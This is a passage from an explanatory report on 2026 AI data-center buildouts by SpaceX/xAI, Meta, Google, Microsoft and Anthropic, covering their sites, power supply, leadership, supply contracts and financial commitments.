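| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | Running |
| Minihard | Memphis, Tennessee | Under construction |
| Macrohardrr | Southaven, Mississippi | Under construction |
| 8425 Tulane Road | Southaven, Mississippi | Planned |

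The Tulane Road site used to be a police training ground, so it is probably the Gun Range. The Information reported around the start of September that SpaceX kept postponing sites outside Memphis, including in Texas. SpaceX is now also building at Starbase in Texas, so there is less reason to doubt that it will build outside Memphis.

Power supply is the stronger reason for doubt. SemiAnalysis counts just over 8 GW under Musk's control, less than the capacity it has identified, and says SpaceX often finds power for a site only after construction starts. A 15 GW power plant would be more than eight times the size of the one in Southaven. There are also fewer experienced managers, and adding backup equipment and doing more testing will take time. Even 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2027 would be remarkable, but it seems considerably more likely than 13 GW.

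Musk has long said that electricity is the main limit on AI, and his long-term solution is to put data centers in orbit. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, he predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight and need no grid connection or local permit. But the operator has to launch every kilogram, get rid of heat by radiation alone and manage without repair crews. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in August that SpaceX planned to launch its first data center satellites, with Nvidia chips, in 2027. For now, nearly all of the company's computing plans are for sites on the ground.

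### Turbines in Southaven

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but most of its electricity has come from a gas plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid could not supply enough power in time, so the company installed portable turbines. Mississippi's environmental regulator let the turbines run without air permits because it holds that portable equipment does not need them for up to a year.

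The civil-rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, calling the site an unpermitted power plant. Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that by July regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. The plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, among the largest in the state. Residents complain about exhaust and a constant drone that keeps children awake, and a $7 million sound wall has done little to help.

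The US Justice Department intervened on the company's side in June and asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. These reasons for keeping the turbines on don't settle whether they needed permits.

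In July the company agreed with the Mississippi regulator to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027. It will replace them with turbines of the same kind, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), so the neighbours may not notice much difference. Mississippi has permitted 41 turbines there (Faisal, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*, 2026), and the permits give regulators emission limits to enforce.

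A grid connection should help more. On 29 November Musk announced a 500-kilovolt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned regional utility, and said it would supply almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) pointed out that TVA had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. TVA has since announced the connection, according to IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026), but the gigawatt figure is still Musk's. SpaceX still plans to use a dedicated gas plant as the main source and gradually increase the grid's share.

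Batteries cover short power gaps and smooth out the sharp swings in demand that training causes. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reports that a July satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks at the Memphis hub. By November SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage at Colossus 2, enough to supply one gigawatt for about six hours.

Southaven's leaders have mostly welcomed the expansion. The city gave the company the Tulane Road land in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against the design plans, called the deal an offer the city "couldn't really refuse", but objected that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished". Neighbouring Olive Branch passed significant restrictions on data centers in August. SpaceX has been trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, which Knuhtsen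 and colleagues say would reduce noise complaints and provide housing for construction workers.

### Who runs Meta's building programme

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced two training clusters in July 2025. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, was to open in 2026 at about 1 GW. Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, was to grow to as much as 5 GW over several years. He said Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in compute.

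In January 2026 he put the work under a new organisation, Meta Compute. He said Meta would build tens of gigawatts this decade and hundreds over the longer term, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms creates new organization to lead its AI infrastructure buildout* (2026). Prometheus and Hyperion total roughly 6 GW, so reaching tens of gigawatts will require several more sites of Hyperion's size.

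Zuckerberg named two heads, who both reported directly to him, according to Mann's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz*. Santosh Janardhan, who joined in 2009 and became head of infrastructure in 2022, was to design, build and run the data centers. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, took charge of long-term capacity planning and supplier deals. Dina Powell McCormick, a former Goldman Sachs executive who had just become Meta's president and vice chairman, was to work with governments and investors on financing.

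The arrangement lasted less than a year. On 11 November Janardhan told staff that he was handing over to Dave Brown, who had joined in July after about 19 years at Amazon, most recently as a senior vice president in its cloud business. Janardhan will help with the handover through the first quarter of 2027 and then advise Meta Compute. *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down* (Quasim, 2026) quotes him as saying it was time to "pass the baton".

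Powell McCormick and Gross now lead Meta Compute, and Brown runs infrastructure within it, according to EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026). Rachel Peterson was vice president of data centers as of August, when *Meta executive offers data center insights* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on an interview with her. The current posts of the three Stargate leaders who left OpenAI for Meta in April are unclear. Peter Hoeschele's experience with partnerships would fit best in Gross's group.

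### Prometheus

Meta has finished the first phase of Prometheus and used it to train its Muse models. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread across ordinary data centers, purpose-built ones and quickly assembled structures, all connected by miles of fibre into a single machine. Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs.

Linking separate buildings is a version of the problem that SpaceX had with Colossus 1, and Meta seems to have handled it better. Meta reports that when it trained its Muse Wonder models, the cluster spent more than 85% of its time on useful work in the main training stage and more than 90% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error. Interruptions came about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, and Meta has since improved that to 54,000. At that rate, a job using 100,000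 GPUs would still stop about every half hour, so fast recovery matters as much as preventing faults.

Meta calls Prometheus "gigawatt-scale", but it is probably not running a full gigawatt yet. Epoch AI does not rank it above OpenAI's Abilene campus, which has an estimated 824 MW of IT load.

### Hyperion

Hyperion is still under construction. Its budget rose from $10 billion when work began in December 2024 to $27 billion by October 2025 and more than $50 billion by July 2026, according to *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026). Meta expanded the planned campus from about 2 GW to more than 5 GW, which accounts for much of the increase.

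The $50 billion excludes chips. With them, the total reaches about $250 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026). That is around $50 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $38 billion Epoch AI assumes. Newer chips may account for some of the difference.

Meta owns only 20% of the original project, through a joint venture it formed in October 2025. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own the other 80%. Meta leases the buildings back for four years at a time. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the investors for the buildings' lost value. So Meta raised the money without putting all of it on its own balance sheet, but it kept much of the risk that it won't need the site. Blue Owl's role in the expansion is unclear.

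The utility Entergy plans to build ten power plants for Hyperion, along with 1.5 GW of solar power and storage and more than 100 miles of transmission lines. Meta says it pays the full cost of the power its data centers use, but consumer groups are not convinced. When the state regulator approved three gas plants for the site in August 2025, Meta's contract was for 15 years, while gas plants usually last 30 years or more. If Meta left after 15 years and no other large customer replaced it, households could have to pay the remaining cost of the plants.

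The effects have been very uneven within Richland Parish, which has about 20,000 people and is one of the poorest parishes in Louisiana. Teachers are getting $50,000 bonuses and local businesses have gained, as Meta emphasises, but rising housing costs are pushing some families out of their homes.

### Zuckerberg on building too much

Zuckerberg has acknowledged that Meta may be overbuilding. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. He argued that if superintelligence arrived early, a company without enough compute would miss the most important technology in history. The next month he told investors that, in the worst case, Meta would slow new construction for a while and grow into the capacity it had already built.

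That fallback works better for land, buildings and power lines than for chips, which lose much of their value within a few years. According to the figures for Hyperion, chips and related items make up about 80% of the cost. Meta can limit its losses by waiting to order them until it knows how much capacity it needs, but only if suppliers can deliver at short notice.

Meta's advertising business gives it more room for error than OpenAI has, though that room is shrinking. Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion on capital projects in 2026. In the third quarter that spending reached $34.9 billion, and free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion. In October, S&P Global Ratings kept Meta's credit rating at AA- but changed the outlook from stable to negative.

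## Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google, like Meta, can pay for much of its computing with profits from advertising. Google and Microsoft also rent capacity to outside companies. One of their largest customers is Anthropic, which owns very little of the hardware it uses.

### Google's chips and data centers

Google has designed TPUs for 12 years. It chooses the architecture, and Broadcom helps turn that into a chip that a factory can make. Google also designs the racks, the network and the building, so it can fit them to each other. It also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. *Google Cloud CEO* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, said in September 2026 that Google's AI servers earn back their cost in under two years and that TPUs do so in half the time GPUs take. Kurian sells TPUs, so his comparison calls for some caution. But most of the value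 of Google's infrastructure contracts is in five-year commitments, which would leave about three years of income after break-even.

Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, cares less about a chip's peak speed than about "goodput", the useful work completed after losses to failures. 张's *谷歌AI基建主管谈* summarises an October 2026 interview in which he said that with 100,000 accelerators something is always broken. Google limits the damage with optical switches, in which tiny movable mirrors steer light from one fibre to another. When a rack fails, software can redirect the light to a spare rack within milliseconds, without anyone moving a cable.

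In 2026 Google split its TPU line into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, because it expects inference to take at least half of its computing. Each chip can still do the other's job, though less efficiently. Vahdat said that if they couldn't, Google would have to predict the mix of work over the chips' six-year life.

Google used to release a new TPU about every two years (Peddie, 2026, *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*). In November, it announced its third and fourth new TPU systems of the year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The cycle is now reported to be six months (Lin, 2026, *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months*). A faster cycle gets better chips into service sooner, but it also leaves a chip meant to last six years well behind the newest model for most of that time.

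### Who gets Google's capacity

Vahdat studied at Berkeley and taught computer science at Duke and the University of California, San Diego, before joining Google in 2010. His team covers chips, data centers, networks and the supply chain, according to Webex's *Infrastructure & AI*. Google made him chief technologist for AI infrastructure in December 2025, and by November 2026 he was also a senior vice president.

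Google DeepMind, products such as Search and YouTube, and cloud customers all compete for what his team builds. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, needs capacity for research and training. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's technology chief, also became Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, to get models into products faster. Kurian needs capacity to sell. They all report to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai said in April 2026 that just over half of that year's investment in machine-learning compute would go to the cloud business. Some of that compute still runs Google's own models, because businesses use Gemini through the cloud.

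The rest of the cloud share helps Google's competitors. DeepMind can't use the TPUs that Anthropic rents, though Anthropic's guaranteed payments help Google afford more. In July 2026 Google began selling TPUs for use in customers' own buildings, but Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that it keeps most for itself. Google is still short of capacity and rents some from SpaceX.

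### Vahdat's six-month doubling

On 6 November 2025, Vahdat told staff that Google had to double its serving capacity every six months and spoke of "the next 1000x in four to five years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Serving capacity is used for inference, so the target doesn't directly cover training.

Doubling every six months gives 256-fold growth in four years (2⁸) and 1,024-fold growth in five (2¹⁰), so the thousandfold figure fits five years almost exactly. Reaching it in four years would require doubling about every 4.8 months.

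Google could increase its capacity a thousandfold with far fewer than a thousand times as many data centers. TechRadar's *Google tells employees they need to double their work every 6 months* reports that Vahdat wanted the growth at the same cost and power consumption. In the October 2026 interview, he repeated the target of doubling every six months and said that software improvements probably contribute at least as much as hardware. If each contributes half, hardware capacity has to double only once a year, or grow 32-fold over five years. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so electricity use would grow even more slowly.

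Spending has so far kept up with that pace. Alphabet's capital spending was about $91 billion in 2025, and Peddie reports that its guidance for 2026 has risen to $195–205 billion. Spending can't keep doubling for long, because two more doublings would take it to around $800 billion in 2028. After that, the growth would have to come mainly from better chips and software.

Demand has been growing at about the rate Vahdat described. Pichai reported that cloud customers' use of Google's models rose from 7 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute in October 2025 to 16 billion in April 2026, about a 2.3-fold increase. These figures cover only part of Google's inference, over a single six-month period.

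In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for the buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It is also putting $15 billion into data centers in Finland. In December 2025, it agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centers, for $4.75 billion. The purchase fits Vahdat's view that power is the most basic limit on expansion, ahead of chips and factory capacity.

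Pichai told the same November meeting that 2026 would be "intense". He thought the risk of investing too little was high, and said the cloud business would have grown faster with more compute. But he told the BBC that month that no company, including Google, would be immune if an AI bubble burst.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Fairwater is Microsoft's design for data centers that can jointly train one model over long distances. The first two are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Atlanta, Georgia, roughly 700 miles apart, and Microsoft connects them with a dedicated fiber network. A company that can train across several sites doesn't need to find all the power for a training run in one place.

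Light takes about 6 milliseconds to cross 700 miles of fibre. That is far too long for chips working on the same small piece of a calculation, so they have to sit close together. Fairwater buildings have two storeys partly to keep the cables between racks short. But each site can process its own share of the training data and swap results with the other only once per training step, or less often. A step on a large model usually takes seconds, so the delay is tolerable if the link can carry a huge amount of data at once. There is less public evidence of how well this works than for Meta's Prometheus.

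The Atlanta site started running in October 2025. Microsoft finished its first Wisconsin data center in June 2026, and about 10,000 construction workers helped build it, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The data center now employs about 550 people full-time. Microsoft has begun work on a second building, and Lehr's *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (2026) reports that the village board has approved up to 15.

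Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the Wisconsin site as the "world's most powerful supercomputer." Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene all have larger IT loads. Smith may have meant the most powerful single cluster, which is harder to check.

Microsoft left out backup generators and battery rooms for the accelerators in Atlanta. Rojas (2026), in *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips*, reports that engineers expect the local grid alone to keep the site running 99.99% of the time. That allows 53 minutes of interruption a year, compared with under six minutes at the traditional standard. SpaceX made a similar saving in Memphis, but it was relying on temporary turbines, while Microsoft chose a location with a dependable grid.

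Cawley (2026), in *The 'world's most powerful AI data center' hit with massive class-action lawsuit*, reports that Wisconsin residents sued in July over noise, light and dust from Fairwater. Water is a smaller problem at the new sites, which recirculate their cooling water. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June that such a data center uses about as much water in a year as a restaurant. Uko (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually*, reports critics' reply that this does not address water use at Microsoft's more than 500 existing data centers.

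### Nadella's idle chips

Scott Guthrie has run Microsoft's cloud engineering since 2014, when Nadella left that job to become chief executive. In late 2025, Guthrie was executive vice president for cloud and AI, and Noelle Walsh, a former Dow Chemical executive, was president of the group that builds and operates the data centers.

In a podcast at the start of November 2025, Nadella said Microsoft might have "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". The company had enough chips but not enough finished buildings with power near where it needed them. The remark got a lot of attention because many people had assumed that Nvidia's output was the main limit. He also said that month that he didn't want to buy too much of any one chip generation, because its successor might need a different building.

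A year later Microsoft is still short of finished capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, had expected the shortage to last at least until June 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Microsoft may no longer have chips in storage, since the Wisconsin opening will have absorbed some and it is also taking over the Abilene expansion that OpenAI gave up. It now depends on other builders' schedules as well as its own to meet large commitments to customers such as OpenAI.

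### Who runs compute at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief compute officer is Tom Brown, a co-founder who earlier led the engineering of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Rahul Patil joined from the payments company Stripe as chief technology officer in October 2025, and his responsibilities include compute, infrastructure and inference.

In 2026 Anthropic also hired data-center staff from Google. Their experience should be useful for Anthropic Direct, a programme to set up its own data centers. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) explains that partners will still find the land and power and manage the buildings, and that Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. This is closer to how OpenAI leases whole facilities than to how SpaceX builds them. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its compute spending and to save money in the long run.

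Anthropic's accounts show that it owns little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so Anthropic will need several more generations of chips, or another tenant, to use that power.

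### Anthropic's supply deals

The minimum payments below come from Sean's summary of Anthropic's 2 November filing, made ahead of its share offering. The dates of the Microsoft deal and the April deals come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Some TPU capacity may appear in more than one row.

| Partner and its leader | Signed | Size | Chips | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
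| Amazon Web Services (Matt Garman) | April 2026, extending earlier deals | Up to 5 GW; at least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Trainium | Project Rainier, at New Carlisle, is running |
| Google Cloud (Thomas Kurian) | March 2026, amended up to October | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | TPU | Term began in April 2026; a further $125–150 billion planned for 2028–2031 |
| Google and Broadcom (Hock Tan) | April 2026 | 3.5–5 GW | TPU | Deliveries due from 2027 |
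| Microsoft and Nvidia (Satya Nadella, Jensen Huang) | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033, up from $30 billion | Nvidia GPU | Term began in November 2026 |
| Fluidstack (Gary Wu) | November 2025 | $50 billion of data centers | TPU at Lake Mariner | Sites in development in Texas and New York |

The range for Google and Broadcom reflects two figures. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) cites Anthropic's own total of 5 GW, while InterCapital lists about 3.5 GW, which may cover only the part that Anthropic gets through Broadcom.

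If Anthropic spends less than the minimum it promised Google or Amazon for cloud capacity, it pays the difference. Its contract with Microsoft lets it cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, which gives it some protection against Microsoft's delays.

Anthropic also has smaller suppliers. Forkast describes a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra for 133 MW in Norway. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts about $11.6 billion committed to the network company Akamai. SpaceX supplies capacity too, but either side can end those leases with 90 days' notice.

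Several suppliers also fund Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the rent on its chips. The loan carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. At that rate, a balance left for five years would grow by 54%. The objection to Nvidia's financing of OpenAI also applies here, because the suppliers are partly paying for their own sales.

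### Using several kinds of chips

Anthropic runs most of its computing on three chip families (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs) and is adding AMD's GPUs. It buys from several suppliers partly because no single one makes enough chips for it. This also gives it an alternative in price negotiations and some protection if one supplier is late. Forlini reports that Anthropic's software for sending each job to a suitable chip took "years of significant investment to build".

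The drawback is that engineers have to adapt and test the models separately for each chip family. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse, and one of them came from the software that prepares models for TPUs. Anthropic later said the faults showed up differently on different hardware, which made them harder to find. Anthropic also can't easily combine chip families for a single training run, so spare GPUs are little help to a training job on TPUs. Even mixing generations of Nvidia chips was a problem at Colossus 1.

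Variety also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have their own AI products, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they could put their own needs first or learn about its business from what it orders. Haranas quotes Kurian as saying that no single type of accelerator solves everything, but Anthropic may be moving toward relying mostly on one. 22V Research (2026) estimates that custom chips from Broadcom, which include TPUs, will make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade.

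### Too much compute or too little

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has often described the risks of buying too little compute and of buying too much. In December 2025 he said that a lab that buys too little can't serve its customers and loses them to competitors, while one that buys too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He thought some competitors were taking reckless risks. In February 2026 he said that if a company ordered compute expecting $1 trillion in revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

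Anthropic then bought too little compute. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

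A later filing puts Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations much higher, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The 2030 figure averages about $106 billion a year. Compute cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter, and to keep that share steady Anthropic would need about $183 billion of revenue a year, 2.7 times its third-quarter rate.

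Anthropic's customers have promised much less. They can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has some room to adjust. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, identifies $213.8 billion of arrangements that are conditional or that one side can end. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In a shortage, it can move capacity from research to customers, though this would slow its research. That wouldn't help in a slump, because it would still owe the minimum payments.

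### Anthropic's 50 GW estimate

In July 2025 Anthropic estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW of power capacity by 2028. It expected that training a single leading model could take 5 GW by then.

Amodei gave much higher numbers in February 2026. He said the industry was building perhaps 10–15 GW that year and that the amount was roughly tripling each year, which could mean 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029. These figures cover the whole industry, while the 2025 estimate covered only the United States, so they aren't strictly a revision.

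Anthropic's plans have also grown quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, rising to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. If all of the 2028 capacity were in the United States, Anthropic would account for about 30% of the 50 GW.
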